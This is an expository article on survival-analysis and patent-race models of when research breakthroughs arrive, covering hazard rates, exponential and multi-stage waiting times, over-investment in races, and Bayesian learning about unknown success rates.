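# Economic Models of When Research Breakthroughs Arrive, and the Prior Distributions Behind Them

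## Breakthroughs as random waiting times

In the economics of research, a breakthrough is a success that happens on a particular date, such as the proof of a theorem or the first time a device works. Nobody knows that date beforehand, so economists and forecasters treat the wait for it as a random variable. They borrow the mathematics from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things take to happen. Demographers use it to study age at marriage, and engineers use it to study how long fans last. But a given research problem needs solving only once, so there are no earlier waits for the same problem to learn from, and a modeller has to assume a distribution before there is much evidence to fit it to. Economists have proposed quite different distributions, and their predictions differ most for problems that have already resisted decades of work.

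These models simplify by giving each breakthrough a single date. They leave out partial results, which often have some value, and historians' disagreements over who first built what.

Research funders need some estimate of when a breakthrough will arrive, or at least of how much effort it will take. Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts giving every child a laptop, a hard project whose cost a planner could estimate fairly well, with building an economical fusion reactor or settling the Goldbach conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes). Nobody can say how difficult fusion or Goldbach is, even to the nearest power of ten. A funder who ranks projects by future benefit per unit of cost therefore needs a probability distribution over the cost. A funder who doesn't write one down still makes the judgement implicitly when dividing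 the budget.

Governments face this question when they design patents. A longer patent gives firms more reason to search for an invention, but it also makes the public pay monopoly prices for longer, so the best length depends on how much sooner extra spending brings the discovery. *The Optimum Life of a Patent* (Denicolò, 1995) calculates that length assuming that discoveries arrive by a Poisson process, meaning at random with a given rate. It does so separately for a monopolist, for an oligopoly that new firms can enter freely and for perfect competition. A sponsor deciding how large a prize to offer faces much the same calculation. *The timing of innovation* (Reinganum, 1989) surveys the wider economic literature, which starts from a particular innovation and examines how its expected benefits, the cost of research and the rivalry among firms determine how much each firm spends, when the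 innovation appears and which firm gets it.

Forecasters want the probability of a breakthrough for its own sake. Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist by a given year. AGI here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human.

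### The hazard rate and the survival function

Let T be the wait from the start of serious work to success. The survival function S(t) is the probability that the problem is still unsolved at time t. It starts at 1 and never rises. In research, "survival" means continued failure to solve the problem, but the term comes from settings where the event is a death.

The hazard rate λ(t) is the chance of success per unit of time at t, given no success before t. Rodríguez, in *Survival Models*, a chapter of lecture notes from Princeton University, writes it as

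λ(t) = f(t) / S(t)

where f(t) is the probability density of T, the chance per unit of time, as seen from the very beginning, that success falls at t. Since f(t) is also the speed at which S(t) drops, the hazard rate is the proportional speed at which the probability of "still unsolved" shrinks. Adding up those proportional losses from the start to time t gives

S(t) = exp(−Λ(t)), where Λ(t) is the accumulated hazard, the integral of λ from 0 to t.

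The hazard function and the distribution of arrival times determine each other, so a modeller can start with whichever is easier to form a view on, usually the hazard. The probability of success by a given date depends only on the total hazard accumulated by then. If that total is 1, the probability that the problem is still unsolved is exp(−1), or 37%, whether the hazard was 1% a year for a century or zero for ninety years and then 10% a year for ten.

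If the hazard stays at 1% a year, the waiting time follows an exponential distribution, with S(t) = exp(−0.01t). This falls to one half at t = ln 2 / 0.01, about 69 years. After a century 37% of such problems are still open, and after two centuries 14%. The mean wait is 100 years, well above the median, because some problems stay open for a very long time. Rodríguez treats the exponential distribution as central to the theory but doubts that it is realistic enough to use on its own.

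Some models divide the work into separate trials, say one a year, each of which succeeds or fails. The hazard is then the probability that a trial succeeds, and S is the product of the chances of failure. Stanford University's *Survival analysis* notes point out that the exponential formula is then exact only if each hazard h enters the sum as −log(1 − h). At 1% a year, this correction only changes the chance of remaining unsolved after a hundred trials from 36.8% to 36.6%. It matters more when a single trial is likely to succeed. After one trial with a 50% chance of success, the chance of remaining unsolved is 50%, but the uncorrected formula gives exp(−0.5), or 61%.

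People easily confuse two probabilities of success in a given year. If each year of work has a 1% chance of success, the unconditional probability that success comes in year 50, judged before work begins, is 0.99^49 × 1%, or about 0.61%. The hazard, which is the probability of success in year 50 given 49 years of failure, is still 1%. The unconditional probability declines each year even though the problem gets no harder, because a late success requires all the earlier years to have failed. A forecaster who still uses it after 49 years of failure will understate the chance of success in year 50 by nearly two fifths.

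### Luck and ignorance

In the example, everyone knows that the rate is 1%, so all the uncertainty about the date is luck. With a real problem, nobody knows the rate. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to Davidson's framework by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, distinguishes p, the fixed chance that a trial succeeds, from the probability that a forecaster should give to success in the next trial. The forecaster's probability reflects a belief about p. As failures accumulate, that belief changes while p stays the same, so the forecaster's hazard can fall even when the true hazard is constant.

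A prior is the probability distribution someone holds before considering a particular set of evidence. A prior over p, or over the total effort the problem will need, represents ignorance of how hard the problem is. Davidson says explicitly that his probabilities are reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances.

The distinction matters to a funder with many projects. If the funder backs a hundred separate problems, each with a known 1% chance of being solved each year, it can expect about 63 solutions over a century, give or take about five, because good and bad luck largely cancel. If the problems instead share an unknown rate that could be 0.2% or 5%, the expected number is either about 18 or about 99, and backing more problems of the same kind does not narrow that gap.

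Cotton-Barratt considers the case where luck plays no role. Each problem has a difficulty D and is solved exactly when the total resources spent on it reach D. If we knew D, the probability of success would jump from zero to one at that point, so it rises smoothly with spending only because we are uncertain about D. He focuses on problems where this uncertainty is severe, which he defines roughly as those where no range from X to 10X holds more than 30% of the probability. For these he suggests, as a rough local approximation, a log-uniform distribution, which spreads belief evenly over the logarithm of D between a lowest and a highest plausible value. Under this distribution, every doubling of total effort within that range has the same unconditional chance of containing the solution.

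With plausible limits of 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, for instance, the prior probability that the breakthrough arrives during any given doubling of effort is about 7.5%, whether the doubling is from 10 to 20 researcher-years or from 50,000 to 100,000. But someone who has already spent 50,000 researcher-years without success must conclude that the next 50,000 are certain to succeed, because the prior gives no probability to anything beyond 100,000. That certainty depends entirely on the upper limit, which may have been a guess.

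Cotton-Barratt leaves out luck, which he grants can speed up or delay researchers, because he expects the correction to be small. A rough check supports him for the problems he has in mind. If the hazard is constant and known, so that only luck affects the date, about 70% of the probability falls between roughly a quarter of the mean wait and two and a half times the mean, which is a tenfold range. His criterion allows at most 30% in any tenfold range, so on those problems ignorance of the difficulty spreads the date much more widely than luck does. The argument fails for a problem whose difficulty people know to within a factor of two or three, where luck causes most of the uncertainty about the date.

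### What every model has to assume

A model of a breakthrough's date assumes that the hazard, the chance of success in the next year given none so far, rises, stays flat or falls over time. It rises if researchers must finish earlier stages before the last one becomes possible, since they cannot succeed in the opening years. It stays flat if each year's work has the same known chance of success, regardless of past failures. It falls if failure is evidence that the problem is hard. The age of an unsolved problem is therefore a reason for optimism about next year if the hazard rises, for pessimism if it falls, and for neither if it is flat.

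Success is certain in the end only if S(t) goes to zero, which Rodríguez shows requires the accumulated hazard to grow without limit. A hazard that falls in inverse proportion to time meets this condition, though slowly, but one that starts at 1% a year and halves every fifty years adds up to only 0.72 over all future time, so 49% of such problems are never solved.

A modeller can instead assign some probability to the problem having no solution. If one problem in five is impossible and the rest have a hazard of 1% a year, half of all problems are still open after 98 years, compared with 69 years for the solvable ones alone. The mean wait no longer exists, although the median does. Rodríguez makes the same point about marriage: one can state the age by which half the population has married, but not an average age at marriage for a population that includes the lifelong single. He also warns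 that the hazard among those who eventually marry is always higher than the hazard in the whole population. For the same reason, estimating waiting times from a list of solved problems makes research look quicker than it is. Cotton-Barratt sees it as a drawback of the Pareto distribution, a common model of extreme ignorance, that it treats every problem as eventually solvable.

The model also needs an input measure, the quantity used to measure the wait. The simplest is calendar years. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a study of rival firms pursuing one discovery, instead makes each firm's hazard depend on its accumulated experience, the total time it has spent doing research. Researcher-years extend this idea to a whole field, and for AI one can also count computation.

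Measuring the hazard per researcher-year instead of per calendar year can change the forecast a great deal. If a problem has a 1% chance of being solved per hundred researcher-years, a steady field of a hundred people has a median wait of 69 years. If the field starts at a hundred people and grows by 5% a year, the median drops to about 30 years. The hazard per researcher-year is constant in both cases, but the hazard per calendar year rises as the field grows.

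Davidson prefers to define a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far, or in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. He does so because uncertainty about the effort required spans several powers of ten, and because each further 1% of technological progress seems to him a similar step. If every such trial has the same chance of success, the hazard per calendar year is constant in a field whose workforce grows exponentially at a steady rate, but falls in a field of constant size, because each year adds a smaller percentage to the total.

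So a claim that the hazard rises or falls needs a unit, such as per year or per 1% increase in effort. The log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, shows why. Minitab's *Uses of the lognormal distribution to model reliability data* describes its hazard as climbing quickly to a maximum and then declining, and the documentation of the statistics program JMP recommends the distribution for times that range over several powers of ten. Both descriptions are per unit of time. The same distribution's hazard per 1% increase in time or effort never stops rising. This is why Davidson, who measures the hazard per percentage increase, would consider a log-normal only where there is an end-point, an amount of effort by which success is very likely.

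The table lists the distribution families that economists and forecasters use most. It gives each family's hazard per unit of time or effort, except for the beta-geometric, whose hazard is per trial.

| Family | Shape of the hazard rate | Situation it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Flat | The rate is constant and known, and only luck is uncertain |
| Erlang | Starts at zero, rises and levels off | Researchers must finish several stages in turn, each with the same known rate |
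| Two-point | Falls towards zero | The problem either has a known rate of success or is impossible |
| Lomax and Pareto | Falls, eventually in inverse proportion to time or effort | The rate is constant but unknown; Pareto where there is no idea even of the scale of the difficulty |
| Beta-geometric | Falls from each trial to the next | Separate trials with a constant but unknown chance of success |
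| Log-normal | Rises to a peak, then falls | The wait is the product of many factors and could span several powers of ten |
| Log-uniform | Zero below the lower limit, then falls, then climbs steeply near the upper limit | The order of magnitude is unknown, but there are credible limits at both ends |

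## Models with a known success rate

Much of the economics of when breakthroughs arrive comes from the study of patent races, in which several firms pursue the same invention and only the first to succeed gets the patent. In the standard version, each firm's hazard rate is constant and everyone knows it, so once the firms have chosen their spending, the date and the winner depend only on chance.

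In Loury's (1979) *Market Structure and Innovation*, each of n identical firms makes a single decision, which is how large a lump sum x to pay at the start. This gives the firm a constant hazard rate h(x), which rises with x but eventually with diminishing returns. The first firm to succeed receives a perpetual income, and the others receive nothing.

If firm i has a constant hazard rate hᵢ, the probability that it has not succeeded by time t is exp(−hᵢt). If the firms' luck is independent, the probability that none of them has succeeded is the product of these terms, exp(−(h₁ + … + hₙ)t). The wait for the first success is therefore exponential, and its rate is the sum of the firms' rates. In a short interval dt, firm i succeeds with probability hᵢdt and some firm succeeds with probability (h₁ + … + hₙ)dt, so firm i is the first to succeed with probability hᵢ/(h₁ + … + hₙ). This probability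 does not depend on t, so knowing when the breakthrough happened does not help identify which firm made it.

If five firms each have a hazard of 4% a year, the total is 20% a year, the mean wait is 5 years and each firm has a 20% chance of winning. One firm alone would take 25 years on average. If one of the five doubles its rate to 8%, the mean wait falls only to about 4.2 years. That firm's chance of winning rises to one third, and each rival's falls to one sixth.

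The firms' success rates can be added only if the firms succeed independently of one another. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* criticises this assumption as unsatisfactory in Loury's model and others of the time. If all five firms test the same idea in the same way, they succeed or fail together. The total hazard is then 4% a year rather than 20%, and the mean wait is 25 years however many firms join.

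Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, apply the same structure to academic research, with scientists in place of firms. They represent each scientist's ability and resources by a number h and set the hazard at h/d, where d is the difficulty of the problem. In their example, three linguists, Alice (h = 10), Bob (5) and Carol (4), consider deciphering some Palaeolithic symbols with d = 5. If Alice and Bob take part, the total hazard is 3 per unit of time and Alice wins with probability two thirds. Given the reward and costs in the example, Carol would then expect a loss from joining. But if Alice and Carol take part, the total hazard is 2.8 and Bob would expect a loss from joining. So even when everyone knows every hazard rate, there can be more than one stable set of entrants, and therefore more than one expected breakthrough date.

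### Why races can draw too much spending

Suppose each firm can set up one laboratory for $10 million, and each laboratory has a hazard of 4% a year. The patent is worth $100 million on the day of the discovery, and the discount rate is 5% a year. If the total hazard is H, the expected present value of the patent is 100 × H/(H + 0.05) million dollars, and each firm has an equal expected share of it.

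| Laboratories | Mean wait (years) | Value of the patent today ($m) | Each firm's expected winnings ($m) | Value added by the last laboratory ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 44.4 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 61.5 | 30.8 | 17.1 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 70.6 | 23.5 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 80.0 | 16.0 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 3.1 | 86.5 | 10.8 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 87.8 | 9.8 | 1.3 |

If the public gains exactly what the patent is worth, two laboratories are best, because a third would add $9 million of value but cost $10 million. A third firm still enters because it expects to win $23.5 million. Firms keep entering until there are eight, since a ninth would expect to win less than it pays. The eight spend $80 million on a patent worth $86.5 million. Two laboratories would take four times as long on average but leave a net gain of about $42 million instead of $6 million.

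Most of what a late entrant expects to win would otherwise have gone to its rivals. If the rivals' combined hazard rate is a and the discount rate is r, only a fraction r/(a + r) of the entrant's expected winnings is new value. This fraction is small when the rivals would soon have made the discovery anyway. For the fifth firm, it is 5/21, or 24%.

Loury finds that with a fixed number of firms, each spends more on research than is best for society because it ignores the losses it causes the others, and that too many firms join when entry is free. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, also find that competition in research can push innovation beyond the best level, and that firms may do research too fast while taking too little risk.

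These results leave out the possibility, which Loury sets aside, that the public gains more from an invention than the winner earns. In the example above, eight laboratories are no longer too many once the public's gain reaches about six times the patent's value. The race models provide one reason why spending might be excessive, but showing that actual spending is excessive would also require an estimate of the public's gain.

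Economists also disagree about how a firm responds to more competition. In Loury's model, each firm spends less when it has more rivals because its initial payment is less likely to pay off, although the first success still comes sooner. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) changes only how firms pay. Each firm pays a fixed cost at the start and a running cost x for as long as the race lasts, and it spends more when it has more rivals.

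Rivals lead a firm to spend more on research because they increase what it gains by succeeding now. A firm that succeeds gets the prize V but gives up its place in the race, which had some value U because the firm might have won later, so its gain is V − U. Additional rivals reduce U, since one of them will probably win first, and so they increase the gain. Suppose that a prize is worth 100, the discount rate is 5% and a hazard of q costs 500q² a year. A firm on its own chooses a hazard of 6.2% a year, while two equal rivals choose 7.7% each, which raises each firm's annual spending by about half.

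Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, lets firms change their spending during the race and lets imitators earn something too. If the patent gives perfect protection, more rivals again mean more effort from each firm. If imitation is profitable, more rivals can mean less effort. Even when imitators earn as much as the inventor, firms in this model still invest in research, because everyone else might fail. Reinganum's later survey presents these models as successive extensions. Kamien and Schwartz had analysed one firm's decision in 1976 with its rivals' behaviour taken as given, and Loury then solved for all the firms together. The conclusions about rivalry changed, but each of these three models of a full race kept the exponential distribution.

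### From one breakthrough to economic growth

A Poisson process produces a series of events, which makes it useful for modelling an economy where each innovation replaces the last. *A Model of Growth through Creative Destruction* (Aghion and Howitt, 1992) assumes that research produces innovations at a Poisson rate that depends on how many people work in research. Each innovation multiplies productivity by a fixed factor γ > 1. The innovator earns a monopoly profit until the next innovation replaces theirs.

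The average growth rate follows in a few steps. Let λ be the total arrival rate and let N(t) be the number of innovations up to time t. Starting from A₀, productivity at t is

A(t) = A₀ × γ^N(t), so ln A(t) = ln A₀ + N(t) ln γ.

The expected value of N(t) is λt. The logarithm of productivity therefore rises by λt ln γ on average over t years, and dividing by t gives

average growth rate = λ ln γ.

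If an innovation arrives every four years on average and raises productivity by 10%, growth averages 0.25 × ln 1.1, or about 2.4% a year. Luck still matters over fairly long periods. Forty years would bring ten innovations on average, give or take about three. At the same underlying rate, the economy would grow by 1.7% a year with seven innovations and by 3.1% with thirteen.

Economists can't infer the arrival rate from average growth alone. One innovation a year that raises output by 2.4% gives about the same average growth as one every four years that raises it by 10%. The variance of annual growth, λ(ln γ)², is about four times as large in the second case, but many other things also make growth vary. A good record of steady growth is therefore weak evidence about how long any particular breakthrough will take.

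Repeated innovation can also lead to too little research, because a firm ignores the benefit to later innovators who build on its work. The firm also ignores the profits it takes from the previous innovator, which encourages too much research, as in a patent race. In Aghion and Howitt's model, either effect can be larger.

### Why economists chose the exponential

Reinganum says she uses the exponential distribution because it is convenient and makes her results comparable with earlier work that used it. The distribution is convenient because the firms' success rates add up, each firm's chance of winning is its share of the total rate, and firms in her model can plan their effort as a function of time alone, without tracking how much anyone has learned. She says this last result won't carry over to other distributions.

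She also offers a more philosophical reason. If one reads the distribution as the firms' shared belief, it is an extremely "diffuse" prior, because as long as success hasn't come, each further bit of knowledge is as likely as any other to bring it. A prior can be diffuse in this sense even when the firms know a lot about the project. Here they know the success rate exactly, so only luck makes the date uncertain. The date would be far more uncertain if they didn't know how difficult the project was.

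None of this is evidence that real waits are exponential. Bergstrom and colleagues do cite some evidence in a footnote, Huber's finding that patents and papers are spread over careers in a way consistent with exponential solution times. But someone with many projects running at once can publish at fairly random intervals even if every project goes through a long period in which success is impossible. Huber's finding therefore supports a Poisson process for a researcher's output much more than it supports an exponential wait for one hard problem.

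The exponential also has a property that many readers will find implausible for research. It is memoryless, meaning that the remaining wait doesn't depend on how long the work has already lasted. The probability of another t years without success, after s years without it, is

S(s + t)/S(s) = exp(−λ(s + t))/exp(−λs) = exp(−λt),

which is the same as at the beginning. A firm with a hazard of 4% a year expects to wait 25 years when it starts. After 25 years of failure it still expects to wait 25 more.

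One consequence is that no firm can be ahead. A company with twenty years of experience and a newcomer whose spending gives it the same hazard are equally likely to make the discovery first. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* objects that such a contest isn't really a race. The objection applies even to Reinganum's model, where firms accumulate knowledge, because their hazard depends only on how fast they are adding to that knowledge, so a large stock gives no advantage by itself.

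The other consequence is that failure gives researchers no reason to quit. If nothing else changes, a project worth starting is worth continuing forever. Bergstrom and colleagues have their scientists carry on until somebody solves the problem. Reinganum's firms stop at a fixed final date, and she suggests that by then they may have become convinced that the innovation is infeasible. But under the exponential distribution they would have no reason to think so, because a unit of effort is as likely to succeed after the final date as before it. She therefore has to assume that they lose hope. Failure itself can cause researchers to lose hope only in a model where the hazard rate is unknown.

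Memorylessness is a defensible assumption for some kinds of work. A laboratory that screens unrelated compounds one after another may learn almost nothing from each failure, and if it has an enormous supply of similarly promising compounds, its chance of success per test stays about the same. But fusion researchers and mathematicians build on earlier results, so the assumption needs support from data in their fields.

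### When experience counts

If a firm's hazard rises with its experience, even a slight head start can decide who does the research. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* analyses two firms that work at a fixed intensity. The patent is valuable enough for one firm to make a profit, but not for two if both continue to the end. Research loses money at first, when the hazard is low, and becomes worthwhile only once a firm has enough experience.

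The firm that started first will be the first to reach the point where staying in the race is profitable even if its rival stays too. From then on it has no reason to leave, and the rival, which would still expect a loss, has to drop out. The rival can work this out in advance, so it drops out at once, even if its chance of making the discovery first is almost as good as the leader's. The memoryless models predict vigorous competition in the same market, so the choice of distribution affects both when a breakthrough comes and how many firms look for it.

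But small changes to the model can overturn the prediction of an immediate monopoly. If the invention requires a preliminary discovery, a firm with less experience may stay in the race because it hopes to make that discovery first and jump ahead. A delay in observing a rival's spending has a similar effect, since a firm that is behind can catch up before the leader reacts.

*An R&D Race with Knowledge Accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) also lets past research raise the current hazard, but allows firms to vary their effort. A firm with a large stock of knowledge can ease off because that knowledge still gives it a chance of success, and under some conditions the firm that is behind works harder to catch up. Dropping the memoryless assumption therefore makes a head start matter, but whether the follower gives up or tries harder depends on whether firms can adjust their effort and on what they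 can observe about each other.

### Spending as a project nears completion

A firm without rivals also has to decide how to spread its spending over time. *Optimal Dynamic R&D Programs* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) starts with a case without randomness. A firm must cover a known distance L to earn a prize, and spending c a year moves it forward at a speed f(c), with diminishing returns. The best plan is to spend more as the project nears completion.

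Spending rises over time entirely because of discounting. The firm would like to delay its costs, but rushing at the end is inefficient. It therefore increases spending gradually, so that the extra progress from another dollar falls at the discount rate. Grossman and Shapiro credit this rule to Lucas, who studied the same problem in 1971. For example, if progress is proportional to the square root of spending and the discount rate is 5%, spending should grow by about 10% a year. With no discounting, it should stay constant.

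Grossman and Shapiro then suppose that the firm knows how fast it is moving but has only a probability distribution for how far it has to go. That distribution implies a hazard rate per unit of progress. The best level of spending rises and falls with the value of the project. If the hazard never falls as the work advances, a firm that begins will never give up, and its spending will rise. Kamien and Schwartz had reached similar conclusions for this case in 1971. If the hazard is constant, though, spending is constant too, because a failure doesn't change the firm's decision. If the hazard falls for a while, the firm may cut its spending or abandon the project.

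They also find that a firm indifferent to risk prefers a project of uncertain difficulty to one known to have the same average difficulty, because it gains more from finishing early than it loses from finishing late by the same amount. But more uncertainty isn't always better, because it can delay the firm's discovery that a project isn't worth finishing. Suppose the prize is worth 100, there is no discounting, and covering a certain distance costs 10. One project has a 25% chance of needing no work, a 25% chance of needing the whole distance, and a 50% chance of needing work that costs far more than the prize is worth. Another has a 50% chance of needing half the distance and a 50% chance of being far too expensive to finish. Both have the same average difficulty, but the first is worth 42.5 and the second 45, because a firm with the second project learns that it is too expensive after spending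 5 rather than 10.

In their last model, chance affects the work itself. A firm has to complete several tasks in order, and each task has a constant hazard rate that depends on current spending. The firm learns nothing from time spent on an unfinished task, so each task is memoryless. The project as a whole is not, because every completed task brings the firm closer to the prize. The firm therefore works harder on each task than on the one before, even if all the tasks are equally difficult.

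If the project has two tasks and the earlier figures still apply (a prize worth 100, a discount rate of 5% and a cost of 500q² a year for a hazard of q), the firm chooses a hazard of 2.9% a year on the first task and 6.2% on the second. Its spending rises more than fourfold, from 0.44 to 1.91 a year, because it is closer to the reward. An outside observer who saw only the budget might wrongly conclude that the remaining work was harder.

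### The hazard rate for two stages

Even if spending never changes, the hazard rate rises when tasks must be completed in order. For example, if a breakthrough needs two successive stages, each with the same constant hazard λ, the total wait follows an Erlang distribution, which has an increasing hazard rate.

The problem can still be open at time t in two ways. Researchers may still be working on the first stage, which has probability exp(−λt). Or they may have completed the first stage at some earlier time s and not yet the second. The probability density of finishing the first stage at s is λ exp(−λs), and the second then remains unfinished for the other t − s years with probability exp(−λ(t − s)). The product is λ exp(−λt), whatever s is. Adding it up over all values of s from 0 to t gives λt exp(−λt). The probability that the problem is still open is therefore

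S(t) = (1 + λt) exp(−λt).

The breakthrough can happen only if researchers have reached the second stage. Given that the problem is still open, the probability that they have is λt/(1 + λt). Multiplying by the hazard in that stage gives

λ(t) = λ × λt/(1 + λt) = λ²t/(1 + λt).

This starts at zero, reaches half of λ when t = 1/λ, and then approaches λ. The table compares two stages at 4% a year each with a single stage at 2% a year. Both have a mean wait of 50 years at the start.

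| Years without success | Still open, one stage | Still open, two stages | Hazard, two stages (per year) | Expected further wait, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.5% | 98.2% | 0.7% | 45.8 years |
| 25 | 60.7% | 73.6% | 2.0% | 37.5 years |
| 50 | 36.8% | 40.6% | 2.7% | 33.3 years |
| 100 | 13.5% | 9.2% | 3.2% | 30.0 years |
| 200 | 1.8% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 27.8 years |

With one stage, the hazard stays at 2% and the expected further wait stays at 50 years. The chances of success under one and two stages differ most, proportionally, in the early years. One stage gives a 9.5% chance of success in the first five years and two stages give 1.8%, even though the mean wait is the same. A forecaster who fits only the mean can therefore misjudge the chance of early success by a factor of five.

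The two-stage hazard in the table rises smoothly because the forecaster doesn't know which stage the researchers have reached, and each year that passes makes it more likely that they have finished the first. The researchers themselves may know, in which case they see a hazard of zero until they finish the first stage and 4% a year afterwards. A forecaster who learned that they had the preliminary result would immediately raise the estimate to 4%, and one who learned that they still lacked it would lower the estimate to zero.

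In Green and Taylor's *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (2016), a project needs two breakthroughs, and only the researcher can see whether the first has happened. The best contract guarantees funding up to a certain date. If the researcher reports progress by then, the funder sets a fairly short final deadline. If not, the project goes on probation, and the funder ends it at random, at a constant rate, until the researcher reports progress. The threat of termination is meant to discourage the researcher from taking the money without doing the work, and is not a response to the problem looking harder over time.

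Adding stages while keeping the average at 50 years makes the date more predictable. With ten stages at 20% a year, the standard deviation is only about 16 years, compared with 35 for two stages at 4% and 50 for one stage at 2%. This precision depends on knowing the number of stages and how quickly researchers finish each one. For an unsolved problem, the list of stages is usually a guess, and people may discover a missing stage only when they reach it, so a ten-stage model can easily give a narrower forecast than anyone's knowledge justifies.

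### Letting firms choose the distribution

All of these models fix a family of distributions, and firms select one from it by choosing how much to spend. *Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer 2026) instead lets each firm choose any distribution of breakthrough times, including one with some probability of never succeeding. The first firm to succeed gets a prize whose value falls with time at the discount rate r. Each distribution has a cost, and the cost function can be quite general.

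In one class of costs that Whitmeyer considers, a firm pays for its probability of having succeeded by each deadline, and extra probability at a given deadline may cost more when that probability is already high. An earlier breakthrough is expensive because it also raises the chance of success by every later deadline. If extra probability at a given deadline always cost the same, choosing a distribution would amount to picking a date at random from a list with a fixed price for each date.

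In a symmetric equilibrium, where all firms choose the same distribution and none gains by changing it, no firm puts a lump of probability on a single finite date. If all firms did, any one of them could win all the ties by moving its lump slightly earlier. Firms can still put a lump of probability on never succeeding.

The main result compares this equilibrium with the choice of a planner who assigns one distribution to every firm and wants the greatest total value after costs. Let H(t) be the probability that a given firm has succeeded by time t. With n firms, a firm that succeeds at t expects

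private value = exp(−rt) × (1 − H(t))ⁿ⁻¹,

which is the discounted prize times the chance that all its rivals are still without success. The planner counts only the time saved, because a rival might have made the same discovery later. The planner's value is

social value = ∫ r exp(−rs) × (1 − H(s))ⁿ⁻¹ ds, from s = t to infinity.

If the rivals have a constant combined hazard a, the second expression is r/(a + r) times the first. The same fraction appeared in the patent race, where it was 24% for the fifth firm.

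Whitmeyer proves that in equilibrium each firm is at least as likely to have succeeded by any given date as it would be under the planner. A first breakthrough by that date is therefore also at least as likely, so the tendency of races to go too fast doesn't depend on the exponential distribution. Like the older models, the result assumes that the firms' luck is independent and that the planner values the discovery at exactly what the winner receives.

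The proof covers many cost functions, and firms choose different distributions under different ones, so it doesn't show whether the hazard in a real research field rises, falls or stays flat. To find out with Whitmeyer's model, someone would have to measure what it costs to make success more likely by each deadline. For an invention that doesn't exist yet, this is about as hard as estimating the date directly.

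## Models in which researchers learn how hard the problem is

People who have worked on a problem for fifty years without success usually conclude that it is harder than they first thought. Some models allow for this by keeping the constant hazard rate but assuming that nobody knows its value. Researchers revise their estimate of it as the years pass, and a long run of failure can give them a reason to stop.

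### Why the expected rate falls

Let λ be the true hazard rate, and let h(λ) be the prior density over its possible values. If the rate is λ, the probability of t years without success is exp(−λt). Bayes' rule then gives a posterior density proportional to h(λ) exp(−λt). High rates lose weight faster than low ones, because a long period without success is less likely when the rate is high.

Averaging over the prior gives the survival function, and the expected rate m(t) follows from it:

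S(t) = ∫ h(λ) exp(−λt) dλ

m(t) = −S′(t)/S(t) = ∫ λ h(λ) exp(−λt) dλ / S(t).

This expected rate is the hazard that a forecaster should use for the coming year. Differentiating it once more gives

m′(t) = −S″(t)/S(t) + m(t)² = −(E[λ²] − E[λ]²),

where the expectations use the belief at time t. The term in brackets is the variance of that belief, so the expected rate falls at a speed equal to the variance. Basov, Erkal and colleagues (2024), in *Scarcity of Ideas and Optimal R&D Policy*, prove this for a very general class of continuous priors, though the derivation works equally well for a prior with only two values.

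The variance appears because a forecaster can't expect their own estimate to move in a particular direction. In a short interval dt, success has probability m dt and would raise the estimate of λ from m to E[λ²]/m, a jump of variance/m. The average upward movement is therefore variance × dt, and the small drop after a failure has to cancel it.

Someone who gives equal odds to 0.5% and 1.5% a year starts with an expected rate of 1%, and that estimate at first falls by 0.0025 percentage points a year. Someone who gives equal odds to zero and 2% also starts at 1%, but their estimate at first falls four times as fast. If the rate is known for certain, the variance is zero and the estimate doesn't change, which is the exponential case.

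### A problem that may be impossible

Economists have mostly used a two-point prior, in which the problem is solvable at a known rate λ with probability p₀ and is otherwise impossible. After t years of failure, the probability that it is solvable is

p(t) = p₀ exp(−λt) / (1 − p₀ + p₀ exp(−λt)).

The odds p/(1 − p) shrink by a factor of exp(−λt), and the expected rate is λp(t).

If fifty of a hundred similar-looking problems are impossible and the other fifty each have a hazard of 2% a year, researchers will have solved about 32 of them after 50 years. About 18 solvable problems will remain open alongside the fifty impossible ones, so an open problem will have a 27% chance of being solvable. The expected hazard of an open problem will have fallen from 1% to 0.54% a year, although no problem will have become harder.

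The same formula gives a rule for stopping. If research costs c a year and success is worth V, another year of work brings in about λpV, so a funder should stop when p falls to c/(λV). Failure can only lower p, so there is no point in waiting for the odds to improve. With a prize of $100 million, a cost of $0.4 million a year and a rate of 2% if the problem is solvable, the threshold is 20%. A funder who starts with even odds gives up after 69 years, leaving a quarter of all solvable problems unsolved. A funder who knew that the rate was 1% would start with the same expected rate but would never give up.

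All of this assumes that the only possible news is success. Some problems can also end with proof that they have no solution. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai, 2022) models research in which conclusive bad news arrives faster than conclusive good news, so people become more optimistic when no news arrives. Goldbach's conjecture might be like this. Suppose that a proof would come at a rate of 1% a year if the conjecture is true, and a counterexample at 3% a year if it is false. Someone who starts with even odds and sees neither a proof nor a counterexample for 50 years should think the conjecture 73% likely to be true, and their expected rate for a proof rises from 0.5% to 0.73% a year.

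### Races with an uncertain hazard

In a race, firms can learn from each other's results as well as their own. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, points out that when a rival completes an intermediate stage, its lead hurts a firm's chance of winning, but its success also suggests that the project is easier than the firm feared.

The second effect can be large. Suppose every stage has the same hazard, which is equally likely to be 10% or 1% a year, and a rival finishes the first stage almost at once. The odds that the hazard is 10% rise from even to ten to one, and the firm's expected wait to finish a stage falls from 55 years to 18. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, where both firms know the hazard at each level of experience, a firm that is slightly behind often drops out immediately. In Choi's setting, the rival's success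 may give the firm a reason to stay.

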